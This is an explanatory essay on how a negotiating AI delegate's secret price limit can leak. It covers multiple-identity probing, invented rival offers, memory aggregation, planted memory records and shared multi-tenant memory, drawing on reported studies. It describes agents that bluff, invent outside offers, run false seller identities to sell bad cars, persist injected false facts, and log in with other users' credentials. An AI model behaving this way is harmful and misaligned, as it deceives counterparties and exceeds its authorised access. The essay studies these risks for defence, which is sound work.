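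Even when hiding works, it has drawbacks, most clearly the loss of personal service. Suppose now that a low-value café would pay $600, that half of cafés are high-value, and that personal service raises the value of the second delivery from $1,000 to $1,300 for a high-value café but adds nothing for a low-value one. In Acquisti and Varian's model, the roaster could charge everyone $600 at first and then offer a delivery with the service for $1,300. But a high-value café that can hide would take the $600 introductory price twice and gain $800 instead of $400. A roaster that expects this will instead charge $1,000 at first, then $900 for returning customers, with the service included.

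An agent that changes its name also loses any useful reputation, so a café that has held out successfully should want the roaster to recognise it. The café that refused ten deliveries to bring the price down to $599 would be back at $1,000 if the roaster took it for a new customer. It would lose its record of paying on time too, and any credit that came with it.

### Do real buyers hold out?

Buyers often accept offers that reveal their value, even when they will face the same seller again. Buehler and colleagues ran 1,410 buyer–seller relationships of up to ten periods in a laboratory in Switzerland, with students in both roles. One of their four set-ups closely resembles the monthly beans example, because the seller rented out a good and could set a new price each period. In that set-up, only 39% of high-value buyers strategically refused offers that would reveal their value. Sellers were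 much more consistent, and 90% of them raised their price after a buyer accepted.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether language-model agents hold back in this way. The closest is *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), in which nine models bargained over supply contracts with buyers who each had one of two private types. One version, with 540 negotiations, removed every mention of patience and time pressure from the agents' instructions. But each negotiation stood alone, so a buyer had no later price to protect. E-Commerce Bench included repeat purchases, but the scripted supplier held the secret.

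Lost deals in such experiments are also hard to interpret. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that even the strongest agents missed some possible gains. It links this to a 1983 theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which shows that when both sides have private reservation prices, no voluntary and self-financing trading system can guarantee every worthwhile deal. A missed deal may therefore be the result of bad bargaining, or a normal consequence of keeping reservation prices secret.

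A delegate may not hold out unprompted. Many of the models that Liu tested revealed their limit to the counterparty within a single negotiation, and if that happens in the first month, the counterparty will already know the limit in the second. The café's owner can instead estimate how many deliveries lie ahead and give the delegate a ceiling of, say, $600 without mentioning the $1,000. The delegate can't leak a figure it doesn't have, but it will sometimes turn down beans that the café would gladly have bought for $700.

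## What can several identities learn that one cannot?

Just as the café could hide from its roaster behind a new name, the espresso seller can hide from the café by setting up several email addresses and approaching the delegate as several unrelated dealers. This lets the seller get around limits that apply to each counterparty, ask many questions at once, compare the answers that different dealers receive, and create false competition.

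New identities are easy to create. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind them, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). The computer scientist John Douceur showed that a system with no central authority cannot in general stop one party from taking several identities, as *Identity Amortization* (2026) notes.

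### Starting with a clean record

Suppose the café's delegate still answers only two test prices per session. Under one name, the seller needed three sessions between Tuesday and Saturday to narrow the café's maximum to a range of $94. Under three dealer names, the seller can ask the same six questions in one afternoon, two under each name.

The delegate also starts with no suspicion of each new identity. A test price is usually an offer, so a dealer who asks whether the café would pay $5,000 and hears "yes" must either sell or make an excuse. A dealer with one name can't make many excuses before the café stops believing them. With a throwaway identity, the dealer can say the machine has just been sold and never use that name again.

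Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied a related setting in which someone copies an AI model by sending it questions from 50 accounts. Monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none of the simulated campaigns.

### Asking everyone at once

Three dealers who take turns still need six rounds, because each question depends on the previous answer. That may be too slow if the secret is a rival offer that expires overnight. With more dealers, the seller can ask about several prices at once.

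Suppose seven dealers each ask about a different price, from $2,750 to $7,250 in steps of $750. If the delegate answers honestly, the five dealers asking $5,750 or less hear that the price is possible, and the two asking $6,500 or more hear that it is too high, so the maximum must lie between $5,750 and $6,500. A second round of seven evenly spaced prices narrows this to between $5,938 and $6,031, the same range the lone seller reached on Saturday.

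In general, *q* prices divide a range into *q* + 1 parts, and each further round divides the remaining part again. After *r* rounds the seller can tell apart

(q + 1)^r

ranges. To find a maximum between $2,000 and $8,000 to within $100, the seller has to tell apart 60 of them:

| Questions per round | Rounds | Ranges told apart | Total questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 64 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 64 | 9 |
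| 7 | 2 | 64 | 14 |
| 59 | 1 | 60 | 59 |

The seller needs more questions if it asks them all at once. Seven yes-or-no questions can distinguish 128 cases when asked in turn but only eight when asked simultaneously, because a café that can pay $5,750 can also pay $2,750, which rules out most combinations of answers. Asking in parallel therefore makes sense when the seller is in a hurry or each name may ask only a little. But an owner who heard from 59 dealers about the same model in one morning would wonder why.

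Parallel identities are more useful when the delegate's offers are noisy. Averaging the error down to $50 took 36 opening offers. 36 dealers can collect that many in one day, unless the delegate gives them all the same noisy offer.

### Limits that apply to one name at a time

The owner might instead cap the privacy loss at ε for each counterparty. But the seller reads the replies to all *m* dealers together. If the delegate randomises each reply separately, the factors by which they shift the odds multiply, as they do across sessions:

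Pr(all replies, if the maximum is *a*) ≤ e^(mε) × Pr(all replies, if the maximum is *b*)

With ε = 0.1, ten dealers can move the seller's belief from 50% to 73%, and thirty can move it to 95%.

A delegate that recognises a returning seller can keep a running total and stop answering. But here no dealer exceeds 0.1, and the true limit is 0.1 times the number of email addresses the seller is willing to create.

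Auction theory has a well-known case of the same weakness. *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2004) studies the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, a rule for selling several goods at once. Each bidder states what every combination of goods is worth to it. The mechanism divides the goods so that the total stated value is as high as possible, and it charges each winner the loss that its presence causes the other bidders. A bidder with only one name cannot gain by misstating its values.

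This version of their example has two used coffee grinders for sale and puts the numbers in hundreds of dollars. One café values each grinder at $700 and the pair at $1,400. A second café wants only the pair, which it values at $1,200. If the first café bids honestly under one name, it wins both grinders and pays $1,200, the value the second café loses by not getting them.

If the first café instead enters under two names, each bidding $700 for a different grinder, it still wins both, but the rule calculates each name's payment separately. Without the first name, the other bidders could get $1,200 of value by giving the pair to the second café. With the first name present, they get $700, all of which goes to the first café's other name. The first name therefore pays the $500 difference. The other name also pays $500, so the café gets the pair for $1,000 instead of $1,200.

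A cleverer pricing rule can't fully repair this. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction for several goods can always give them to whoever values them most and also make honest bidding under one name the best policy. The same numbers show why:

- If two genuinely separate cafés each want one grinder at $700, each would still win by stating any value above $500. An honest rule can therefore charge each of them only about $500.
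- A single café that values both grinders at $700 must then get the pair for about $1,000, or it would split its bid.
- But a café that values them at only $550 each can now claim to value them at $700. It gets the pair for about $1,000, though the pair is worth $1,100 to it and $1,200 to the second café.

Bidders don't always gain by using false names. Under the VCG rule, for instance, they can't gain when all the goods are identical and each extra one is worth no more to a bidder than the last. The second café doesn't meet this condition, because one grinder alone is worth nothing to it. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) also gives an example in which using false names leaves a bidder worse off.

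### Comparing the answers

By comparing the offers they receive, two dealers can learn something that neither offer reveals by itself. Suppose their machines are identical, but one dealer can deliver on Friday and the other only on the following Wednesday. The delegate opens at $5,000 with the first and $4,400 with the second. The seller doesn't know how far below its maximum the delegate starts, but if the gap is the same both times, it cancels out when one offer is subtracted from the other. Delivery before the weekend seems to be worth about $600 to the café, which suggests a deadline.

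The comparison avoids the bias that averaging couldn't remove, but only for terms such as delivery, not for the maximum itself. Noise still helps the café. If each opening offer has a standard deviation of $300, the difference between two offers has a standard deviation of about $424, so a $600 difference from one pair of dealers is only suggestive. The seller would need 18 pairs to reduce the standard error of the average difference to $100.

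Comparing answers can also expose a bluff. If the delegate tells one dealer that it can't go above $5,200 and then agrees to $5,500 with another, a seller behind both identities knows that the first statement was false. Language models do bluff like this. In the haggling experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, a judge model rated agents' honesty about their own limits from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful). Agents that knew the other side's limit averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. Those agents had only one counterparty, whereas a delegate that bluffs to seven dealers has to keep its story consistent across all of them, which is hard if each session starts with a blank context.

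It's less clear how much the seller gains from varying the dealers' personalities. The agents Liu tested revealed their limits almost as often to friendly counterparties as to ones that probed for them, so changing the tone alone may achieve little.

### Inventing competition

A seller can claim that another café has offered $5,700 without using a second identity. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some AI models invented outside offers, most noticeably OpenAI's small o4-mini. *EvoEmo* (2025), which optimised the emotional tactics of selling agents, attributes this kind of lie to the agents' objective, because mentioning "another interested buyer" is rational if only price counts.

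With extra identities, the seller can supply evidence for the lie. It might pose as three more dealers and quote $6,700, $6,800 and $7,000 for the same model, so that its original offer of $5,900 looks like a bargain. A delegate that checks the market by asking around will find quotes that support the lie, and it can't rely on their wording to tell whether they are independent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that identical reports can come from independent observations, while very different ones can be reworkings of a single observation, and proves that no method can always separate the two cases from the reports alone.

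A textbook auction illustrates how much fake rivals can cost a bidder. Suppose the highest sealed bid wins and the winner pays what it bid. With *n* bidders whose values are spread evenly upwards from zero, each should bid (n − 1)/n of its value. A café that values a machine at $6,000 should bid $3,000 against one rival but $4,800 against four. If three of the four rivals are fake, the café bids $1,800 too much.

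Zeng (2025), in *Identity-Compatible Auctions*, found that the remedy is to hide the number of bidders. Buyers then bid according to how many rivals they expect, which a seller can't change by adding names. Under Zeng's assumptions, a sealed-bid auction of this kind, with a suitable minimum price, is essentially the only one that earns the seller as much as possible and gives neither side a reason to use fake bidders. Zeng cites an estimate that fake bidders made up about 9% of bidders in a sample of eBay Motors auctions and appeared in 22% of the listings. In private haggling, the café's closest equivalent to such an auction is to base its offers on its own estimate of the market and ignore rivals it can't verify.

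Invented offers can also slow a delegate's learning. In *Do Not Trust The Auctioneer*, Foscari, Tullii and Perchet (2026) studied a bidder in a long series of auctions. After losing an auction, the bidder sees the higher of the real rival bid and a fake one. The fake bids never change who wins. But if they make the reports unusable, the guaranteed limit on the bidder's total loss from poor bids grows with the number of auctions to the power of 2/3 instead of 1/2, even though the bidder knows how the fake bids are distributed. Over 10,000 auctions, that limit is roughly 460 units instead of 100, ignoring constant factors.

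Current models may not be especially gullible. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also rated how readily agents accepted claims they couldn't check, on a scale from 0 (very distrustful) through 2 (critical evaluation) to 4 (fully trusting). Agents averaged between 2.2 and 2.7 when facing a better-informed opponent, and between 1.4 and 2.1 when neither side knew the other's limit, as in most real haggling. But each agent heard from only one counterparty, and it might be harder to stay sceptical when four seem to agree.

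### Combining harmless answers

The best experiment on piecing answers together comes from outside negotiation. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) gave each of several AI agents a table of data. One table might link customer numbers to names, another to purchases, and a third might hold insurance claims. No table is sensitive on its own, but together they may show that a man called John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is buying equipment to monitor his heart.

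An attacking agent built on Qwen3-32B questioned the others one at a time and then tried to infer the secret. The researchers gave it a correct plan of what to find out, so the results approximate the worst case. The 119 scenarios also covered harmless inferences that the agents should allow, because an agent that refuses everything would leak nothing.

The first figure in this table is the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker failed completely. The second is the percentage of harmless scenarios in which the questioner succeeded.

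| What the defending agents had | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31 / 69 | 34 / 66 | 71 / 64 |
| Plus a list of sensitive combinations | 36 / 76 | 34 / 67 | 76 / 64 |
| Plus that list and past questions | 30 / 64 | 39 / 74 | 92 / 64 |
| Plus an estimate of what the questioner knows | 89 / 57 | 97 / 53 | 94 / 62 |
| Several votes by the same agent, any of which can block | 97 / 57 | 93 / 61 | 81 / 66 |
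| Pooled records, and any agent can block | 87 / 70 | 90 / 70 | 88 / 66 |

With reasoning alone, the two weaker models stopped only about a third of the attacks. A list of dangerous combinations barely helped. A record of past questions made a large difference only to GPT-5, so it seems an agent has to be fairly capable to use one. Estimating what the questioner already knew blocked nearly all attacks, but it lowered Qwen's and Gemini's success on harmless tasks by 12 to 13 points. Pooling the agents' records blocked 87% to 90% of attacks without such a drop.

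All these models are now old, and the experiment reverses the café's situation, since one attacker questioned several agents, whereas the seller uses several identities to question one. The questions are still split up in a similar way, because each of the delegate's sessions contains only some of them. The best defence is harder to copy, because the agents in the experiment pooled records about a single questioner. The café's delegate doesn't know which dealers are really the same seller, so it would have to pool what it told all of them, including the honest ones.

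Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, looked for the same kind of leak and found none. They recorded teams of two to ten agents working through 485 scenarios from business, finance, healthcare and law, then checked whether pooling what two agents had seen would reveal a protected fact that neither had alone. Across 172,949 pairs, the automated check flagged 503, and the researchers rejected all of them after an audit. Of those, 443 contained no evidence of the true value, and in the other 60 one agent had already seen it in full.

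The two results are compatible. Ogundoyin and Ikram's observers only read what they received, while Patil and colleagues' attacker followed a plan to request each missing piece, in scenarios where the pieces were guaranteed to fit together. Ordinary traffic may rarely contain matching fragments by chance, but a determined questioner can elicit them.

Even in Ogundoyin and Ikram's data, the type of question mattered. Agents disclosed the protected value in 25.9% of the turns scripted as confirmation probes and in at most 2.7% of any other kind. A test price is much like a confirmation probe. A reservation price is also easier to approach gradually than a name or a diagnosis. Counting only fully recovered secrets would make the seller's first parallel round a failure, although it narrowed the possible range of the café's maximum from $6,000 to $750. Patil and colleagues' experiment is therefore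 the better guide for a seller trying to find that limit.

### One seller behind nine names

AI agents can already run several false identities at once. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated a used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest party, played by Gemini 3 Flash, controlled three, six or nine of the sellers and advertised poor cars as better ones, in varied writing styles so the listings didn't look alike. Buyers rated sellers after each purchase. When a false seller's share of positive ratings fell below 0.3, the dishonest party retired that name and opened a new one with a starting score of 0.8.

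With three false sellers, fraud brought in less than 5% of the market's revenue. With nine, it brought in 10% to 17%, depending on which model played the buyers. That is far below the false sellers' 75% share of the names, so the buyers avoided many of the bad cars. They also made fewer bids overall, down from about ten per round to six. Honest sellers kept near-perfect ratings while the false sellers' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but the buyers didn't use this difference consistently.

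A prompt that told buyers to check each price and reputation against the description cut the fraudulent share of revenue by about 30% when there were six false sellers. Karten and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to be a more careful buyer. Training raised the share of false sellers it detected from 88% to 92%, but during training it bought from honest sellers only 17% to 33% of the time.

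The false sellers were trying to sell bad cars, not to learn the buyers' limits. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, likewise describes false identities as a way to fake trades and manipulate reputations. No published experiment seems to have tested whether one party can extract a negotiating agent's secret by posing as several.

The closest set-up is in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where a seller's agent with a secret minimum price bargains with several buyers in separate private chats but has too few messages to haggle fully with all of them. General-purpose models tended to focus on the highest early bid instead of finding out which buyer could pay most. The buyers in the study were separate parties, but this tendency suggests an easy attack in which a fake buyer opens high, uses up the agent's messages and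 then disappears. To test for leaks as well, researchers could let one party control several of the buyers, pool their chats and guess the seller's minimum.

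## What does the agent's own memory add to the leak?

So far, the espresso seller has had to ask for each fragment, under one name or several. A delegate with persistent memory may already have collected the fragments. Its notes can cover every deal it has handled, including conversations the seller had no part in, and one careless reply can reveal several fragments at once.

Here is an illustrative example, which nobody has tested. The café is buying a bread oven, and over the spring its delegate saves three notes:

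| Session | Note | What it shows by itself |
|---|---|---|
| March, booking an installer | The oven should arrive by June 27 | A preferred delivery date |
| April, filling in an insurance form | The café's equipment loan is with Harbour Credit | The name of a lender |
| May, comparing lenders | Harbour Credit renews equipment loans on June 30 if the new equipment is installed; otherwise the borrower must repay at once | A rule for any borrower |

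Together, the notes show that the café must have its oven installed by June 30 or find the cash to repay its loan. No single session contained this deadline, so the owner didn't think to tell the delegate to keep it secret. If an oven seller proposes delivery in July, the delegate might explain that the café can't wait because its loan would fall due. The seller then knows the café will be desperate in the last week of June.

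### How a fact travels from one deal to another

A delegate has to save a fact before it can leak it from memory, and agents save a lot without being asked. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested five commercial AI agents by chatting with them as two invented users and mentioning up to 83 kinds of personal information, without asking the agents to remember any of it. ChatGPT kept 80.7% of the items and Claude 31.3%, and both kept all the financial ones. Specific questions recovered an average of 21 percentage points more of the items than the agents' memory pages showed, so an owner who reviews the memory page could easily miss something.

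Text from other people can also trigger storage. When Jarin and colleagues pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember this", the share Copilot kept rose from 39.8% to 65.1%. A supplier's email might innocently include such a phrase.

Many memory systems then have a language model tidy up the notes. *MEMOIR* (2026), for instance, instructs the model to combine related entries into one shorter entry that preserves every unique fact. Such a merge could put the café's delivery date, lender and renewal clause into a single paragraph.

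When a new message arrives, the system searches its notes and gives the delegate the ones that seem relevant. In the simulated trade negotiations of *TradeWar* (2026), the search first filters the notes by trading partner and product, which would probably keep the insurance form out of a conversation about ovens. A search that looks only for similar meaning doesn't apply these filters, so a question about delivery and payment dates could bring up all three notes.

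The delegate can withhold what it retrieves, but agents often don't. In a proof of concept with adversarial content, Jarin and colleagues had Gemini send emails, and it leaked the stored fact they were testing for in 31.9% of cases. Across the whole test, 71% of the items reached an outside recipient at least once.

Deleting a note afterwards may not help, because copies can survive in chat logs, summaries and search indexes (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*). After Jarin and colleagues deleted all the memories and chats they could, ChatGPT still revealed the information in 26.7% of its answers to direct questions, Claude in 0.6% and Gemini in none.

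These percentages are for consumer assistants holding personal facts, so they may not apply to an agent built for negotiation. But a small café might well use a consumer assistant to negotiate.

### When the agent joins the facts itself

In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents combine scattered facts and reveal the result. Their benchmark, MemJoin, released in October 2026, contains 288 invented cases. Each case spreads a sensitive fact about a person over four or five sessions, so that the full history reveals it but no single session does.

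In one case, the notes together show that the user is repaying rent arrears, as well as where and on what date. The agent later has to tell a letting office about a change of payment date, which it can do without mentioning the arrears. All the tasks are as ordinary as this one, and no attacker tries to extract anything.

Six memory systems each processed the sessions in order, then passed at most five notes to the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which wrote the reply. The model was instructed not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. Yang and colleagues ran every case three times and counted a disclosure if at least two replies stated the complete fact. A complete fact included the service or attribute, the place and the date, all linked to the right person.

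The agent never disclosed the complete fact when it had no history. It did so in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases when it had notes, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9% when it had the full transcripts instead.

The memory systems leaked less than the transcripts partly because they failed to store or retrieve some of the information. LangMem, which had the lowest leak rate, often hadn't stored all three details, so all three reached the model in only 60.2% of trials. Mem0 stored all three in 99.7% of trials but retrieved them all in only 64.8%. When the model received everything in the store, disclosure rose for all six systems, to between 6.6% and 17.7%. A memory system that stores and retrieves more reliably could therefore leak more.

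Notes can also make a connection easier to see. In 56 of the 168 disclosures across the six systems, the same model had not disclosed the fact when given the full transcripts. Some of these may be borderline cases that fell on different sides of the two-out-of-three rule by chance.

The most informative test left the details in place and removed the links between them. The researchers replaced names and identifiers that appeared in several notes with a different label each time. They then compared 207 cases in which the service, place and date were visible both before and after the change:

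| What the model received | Disclosure before | Disclosure after |
|---|---|---|
| Notes from A-Mem | 16.4% | 7.7% |
| Notes from MemGPT | 15.0% | 1.9% |
| Full history, session by session | 25.6% | 8.7% |

In the café's notes, this would be like calling Harbour Credit "Lender A" in April and "Lender B" in May. The notes would still contain the date and the renewal clause, but nothing would connect the clause to the café. A privacy check that searches each note separately for sensitive details would not detect the difference.

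Yang and colleagues also tried several defences on the same two memory systems. In this table, the first figure is the percentage of cases with a disclosure and the second is the percentage of tasks completed:

| Defence | A-Mem | MemGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 / 20.1 | 11.1 / 18.1 |
| Stronger privacy instruction | 13.2 / 20.2 | 5.9 / 20.9 |
| Masking personal details | 0 / 5.2 | 0 / 7.0 |
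| Removing links between notes | 5.6 / 19.2 | 1.4 / 20.6 |
| Passing on only one note | 0 / 13.2 | 0 / 16.0 |
| Filtering the finished reply | 0 / 27.8 | 0.3 / 28.1 |

The filter looks best, but it had extra information about what each task allowed the agent to share. Its higher completion rate came mainly from tasks that required the agent to leave out unrelated personal details. The table doesn't show that removing links made the model refuse more often and become less helpful on tasks that needed content from the notes.

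The low completion rates are a reason for caution. Even with no history, the model completed 12.8% of the tasks, so its memory was helping it little. When the test was repeated with seven open models of 3 to 31 billion parameters, disclosure ranged from 0.7% to 20.1%, with no consistent effect of size. None was a leading commercial model. A stronger model might be better both at connecting the café's notes and at keeping the result secret.

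The rates would probably be higher in a negotiation than in the test for two other reasons. An oven seller would ask follow-up questions, as the attacker in Patil and colleagues' experiment did. The seller also wouldn't need the complete fact, since learning that June 30 matters to the café would be enough.

### More tasks, more leaks

MemJoin gave the agent one task per case, but a delegate may use the same memory for years. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, November 2025) measured how leaks build up with use. It used ten invented people with about 147 personal facts each. For each person, a model wrote messages for about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease, with all of that person's facts in its context. A fact counted as leaked once it appeared in any message where it didn't belong.

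With GPT-5, the share of leaked facts rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. When GPT-5 wrote each message five times, the share reached 25.1%, because it leaked different facts on different attempts. Some facts seem much more likely to leak than others, since five attempts would have brought the share to about 40% if every fact had been equally likely to leak.

A persistent seller can ask the same question in five sessions, or under five dealer names, and the delegate then has five chances to mention something it shouldn't.

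In one of the leaks, the model was negotiating lease terms by message with a landlord and mentioned that the tenant's nursing licence had been suspended. A landlord could infer from this that the tenant's income was at risk and that other landlords might turn the tenant down.

The models often picked the right subject but the wrong details. When writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts, but over five attempts it also leaked 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. This suggests a risk in bargaining, where the offer a delegate should state and the limit it should hide are both prices for the same item.

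Stricter privacy instructions made GPT-5 leak less but also omit more of the facts it needed. The same trade-off appeared between some models. GPT-4o leaked the least (14.8%) but included only 43.9% of the necessary facts, whereas Qwen-3 32B leaked 69.1% and included 57.6%. When Mireshghallah and colleagues enlarged the memory by adding only facts unsuitable for the task, GPT-5 leaked more and included no more of the facts it needed.

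All these models are now old, and the benchmark has flaws. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) argues that many of the facts make sense only alongside others and that many labels are missing. The judge also ignored hints, counting a fact as leaked only if the message stated it in full.

Training can slow the build-up. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small Qwen model leaked about 26% of the facts after 48 tasks on the same benchmark, while a version trained to judge what suits each context stayed below 5%.

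### Inferring a memory the reply never mentions

The tests above count what an agent states explicitly. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues found in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (first released in August 2026) that an agent's routine replies can also reveal which memories were in its context, even when the text doesn't mention them.

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 received random selections from 15 memories about one invented person and wrote ordinary messages. A separate model, trained in advance on Claude's replies, then guessed whether each memory had been present. It flagged 63.8% of the memories that were present and about 31.9% of those that were absent, a difference of 31.9 percentage points. For a judge model that looked for explicit mentions, the difference was only 5.8 points.

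A flag therefore doubles the odds that the memory was there, a privacy loss (ε) of about 0.7. A seller who thought the memory was 50% likely would now think it 67% likely. The seller might learn in this way that the delegate has a loan on file, but not its size or due date. The result covers one profile and one model, and the seller would need to know which model the delegate runs on.

Fairoze and colleagues also reconstructed secret numbers, in the best case 82% of the four-digit numbers that Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to protect. The café's $6,000 maximum is a four-digit number, but open-ended and multi-turn prompts, which are closer to haggling, leaked almost nothing. More forceful instructions to protect the number made it easier to recover from Claude Opus 4.6. This is another reason to give the delegate a lower ceiling instead of the real maximum.

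### Planted records

A counterparty may also be able to put false information into the delegate's memory and benefit from it later. The delegate's notes on what dealers tell it can make their claims look more reliable than they were. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes a memory system that recorded a user's remark about Alice's promotion as a statement that Alice had administrator clearance. Another agent then granted access because of that note. Notes that kept the original uncertainty largely prevented this.

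Merging can also erase the record of who said something. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) warns that an outsider's claim can then look like a fact or standing rule that came from the user. If a dealer says the café's owner is happy to discuss budgets, a careless summary might record this as the owner's policy, and the delegate could then be more open with every dealer.

*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested planted records in 486 cases from online shopping, travel and finance. Averaged over five models, 41.9% of attempts achieved their aim in a later session. False facts worked far more often (73.6%) than attempts to change the agent's preferences (6.8%). A false market price might therefore endanger the café more than a planted instruction to be generous.

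Four filters built to catch malicious prompts detected at most 14.8% of the attacks when they arrived and 36.2% when they resurfaced. The tests didn't involve negotiations, however, and the planted text reached the agent as a request it was supposed to handle. A negotiating agent may be warier of a message from the other side.

### What a delegate loses without memory

The café could avoid these problems by wiping its delegate's memory after every session, but the delegate would then bargain worse against anyone who comes back. It couldn't repeat its first noisy offer, so a returning seller could collect several different offers and average out the noise. It might also contradict an earlier bluff, or forget that it was holding out for a lower price from the roaster.

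A record of past questions can also reveal that a counterparty is probing. A question about $5,750 is unremarkable alone, but it looks like part of a search if the same dealer has already asked about $5,000 and $6,500. Patil and colleagues' results suggested that only a fairly capable model may make good use of such a record. Agents can also keep ratings of the parties they deal with. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), they do this over repeated negotiations in which one party may be a covert adversary.

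These benefits depend on accurate notes. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents that kept condensing their experience into general lessons improved briefly or levelled off, then got worse. Some ended up doing worse than agents with no memory. The tests involved household, science, shopping and app tasks. For a delegate that has to repeat an offer to the dollar, a plain log would be safer than a summary that a model keeps rewriting.

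Such a log needs only the date, the dealer, the question and the answer. It can leave out the lender's name and the owner's limit. Each dealer already knows everything in its own entries, but the delegate still has to keep those entries out of its conversations with other dealers.

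## What leaks when one deployment serves several principals?

Few cafés will build their own negotiating agent. Most will hire a service that runs agents for many customers, possibly including a bakery that wants the same espresso machine, or even the seller. Sharing a service creates two more ways for the café's secrets to leak.

Secrets can leak through two channels. In the data channel, a record that belongs to the café, such as its $6,000 maximum, turns up in a conversation the service is holding for somebody else. In the behavioural channel, no record leaves the café's files. The seller hires the same service, learns how it turns limits into offers, and then works out the café's limit from the offers the café's delegate makes.

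### How one customer's records reach another

Memory systems usually use labels to separate customers' data. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to one account. Mem0, a memory service for agents, keeps all its records in one database but labels each with a user, agent, session and app. Each search returns only the records with matching labels.

This protection fails if a search leaves out the filter. Mudgal and colleagues' *MemLeak* (2026), as Lin and colleagues summarise it, traced leaks between simulated users to searches of a shared store that returned other users' entries. Any one of three fixes blocked the leak: giving each user a separate store, filtering the search by owner, or checking each result's owner before the agent saw it. The same mistake occurs in released software. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark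 for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) found that AgentMemory failed to keep users' data separate, and a later bug report described a missing filter in its shared search.

A filter also needs correct labels, and a service can lose them when a model condenses its notes. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes memory software that condensed users' notes into short facts and stored them with no owner, which made them system-wide. Alice's note that she was meeting Mallory at 3pm, for example, would no longer be tied to Alice. The developers caught the bug before it exposed any outside user and fixed it with one line of code. In a negotiating service, the same bug could turn the café's limit into a general fact about what espresso machines are worth.

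Some services deliberately share notes between users. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that saves one scientist's methods in a research group's common "playbook" and later reveals that scientist's unpublished work to a colleague. A negotiating service has reason to keep a playbook too, because a tactic that worked for one buyer may work for the next. But a tip such as "cafés that open on Monday will pay extra for Friday delivery" contains a customer's deadline. If the service has only one such customer, leaving out the name does little to hide who it is.

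Saved answers can also carry information between customers. *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), a post on the personal software blog tianpan.co, warns about systems that save money by reusing an earlier answer when a new question is similar enough. If the café and the bakery both ask what to offer for the same machine, the bakery may get an answer written for the café.

### A live test of shared memory

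In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial memory service called MemClaw. They divided 24 agents within one customer account into four groups, called fleets. One agent in each fleet wrote two secrets, one for its fleet and one for itself alone. All 24 agents then tried to read all eight secrets, and the access rules prohibited 164 of these 192 attempts. The table also includes two smaller tests.

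| Test | Forbidden requests that returned data |
|---|---|
| Search by meaning, filtered by the agent's own fleet | 72 of 164 (43.9%) |
| Look-up by record number, using a key for the whole account | 164 of 164 |
| Look-up by record number, using one agent's key, after a fix | 0 of 36 |
| Search for facts newly shared within another fleet | 0 of 80 |

The key used in the 164 successful look-ups was supposed to open everything in the account, so those results are less alarming than they seem. Margalit and colleagues found the real flaw in a much smaller test, in which an agent with its own restricted key could still read another fleet's record. The software identified the agent correctly but didn't use that identity to limit what it could read. The operators fixed this the next day, after which the service blocked all 36 forbidden look-ups.

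At least 52 of the 72 search leaks crossed from one fleet to another, since only 20 of the 164 forbidden requests stayed within a fleet. Yet in the separate test with 40 newly shared facts, agents outside the fleet found nothing in 80 attempts. Margalit and colleagues don't reconcile the two results, so it's unclear how often this service's searches would leak in normal use.

Some of the researchers work for the company that makes MemClaw, and none of the tests tried to cross from one customer account to another. If the café's negotiating service holds one account and gives each principal a fleet, the café is relying on the kind of boundary that leaked. The study didn't test the boundary the café would rely on if each principal had a separate account.

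### When an agent acts on someone else's record

An agent that retrieves the wrong record may still ignore it. Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Whose Credential Is It?*, using passwords instead of prices. They pooled 763 logins belonging to 99 simulated users, then had agents do tasks for one user at a time. In the main set-up, the five notes retrieved for a task included someone else's login for 84.7% of the apps that the task required. The agents rarely used these logins. Claude Sonnet 5 never did so in 30 tasks, and a DeepSeek model did so in either 0 or 3 of 60, depending on how the notes were worded.

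The results were very different in a stress test. The researchers removed the user's own login for one app and put another person's in its place. This table shows how many of 35 runs used the other person's account:

| How the note was written | DeepSeek | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the user's own record, no owner named | 31 | 31 | 28 | 33 |
| The same, with the owner's name added at the end | 23 | 28 | 15 | 10 |
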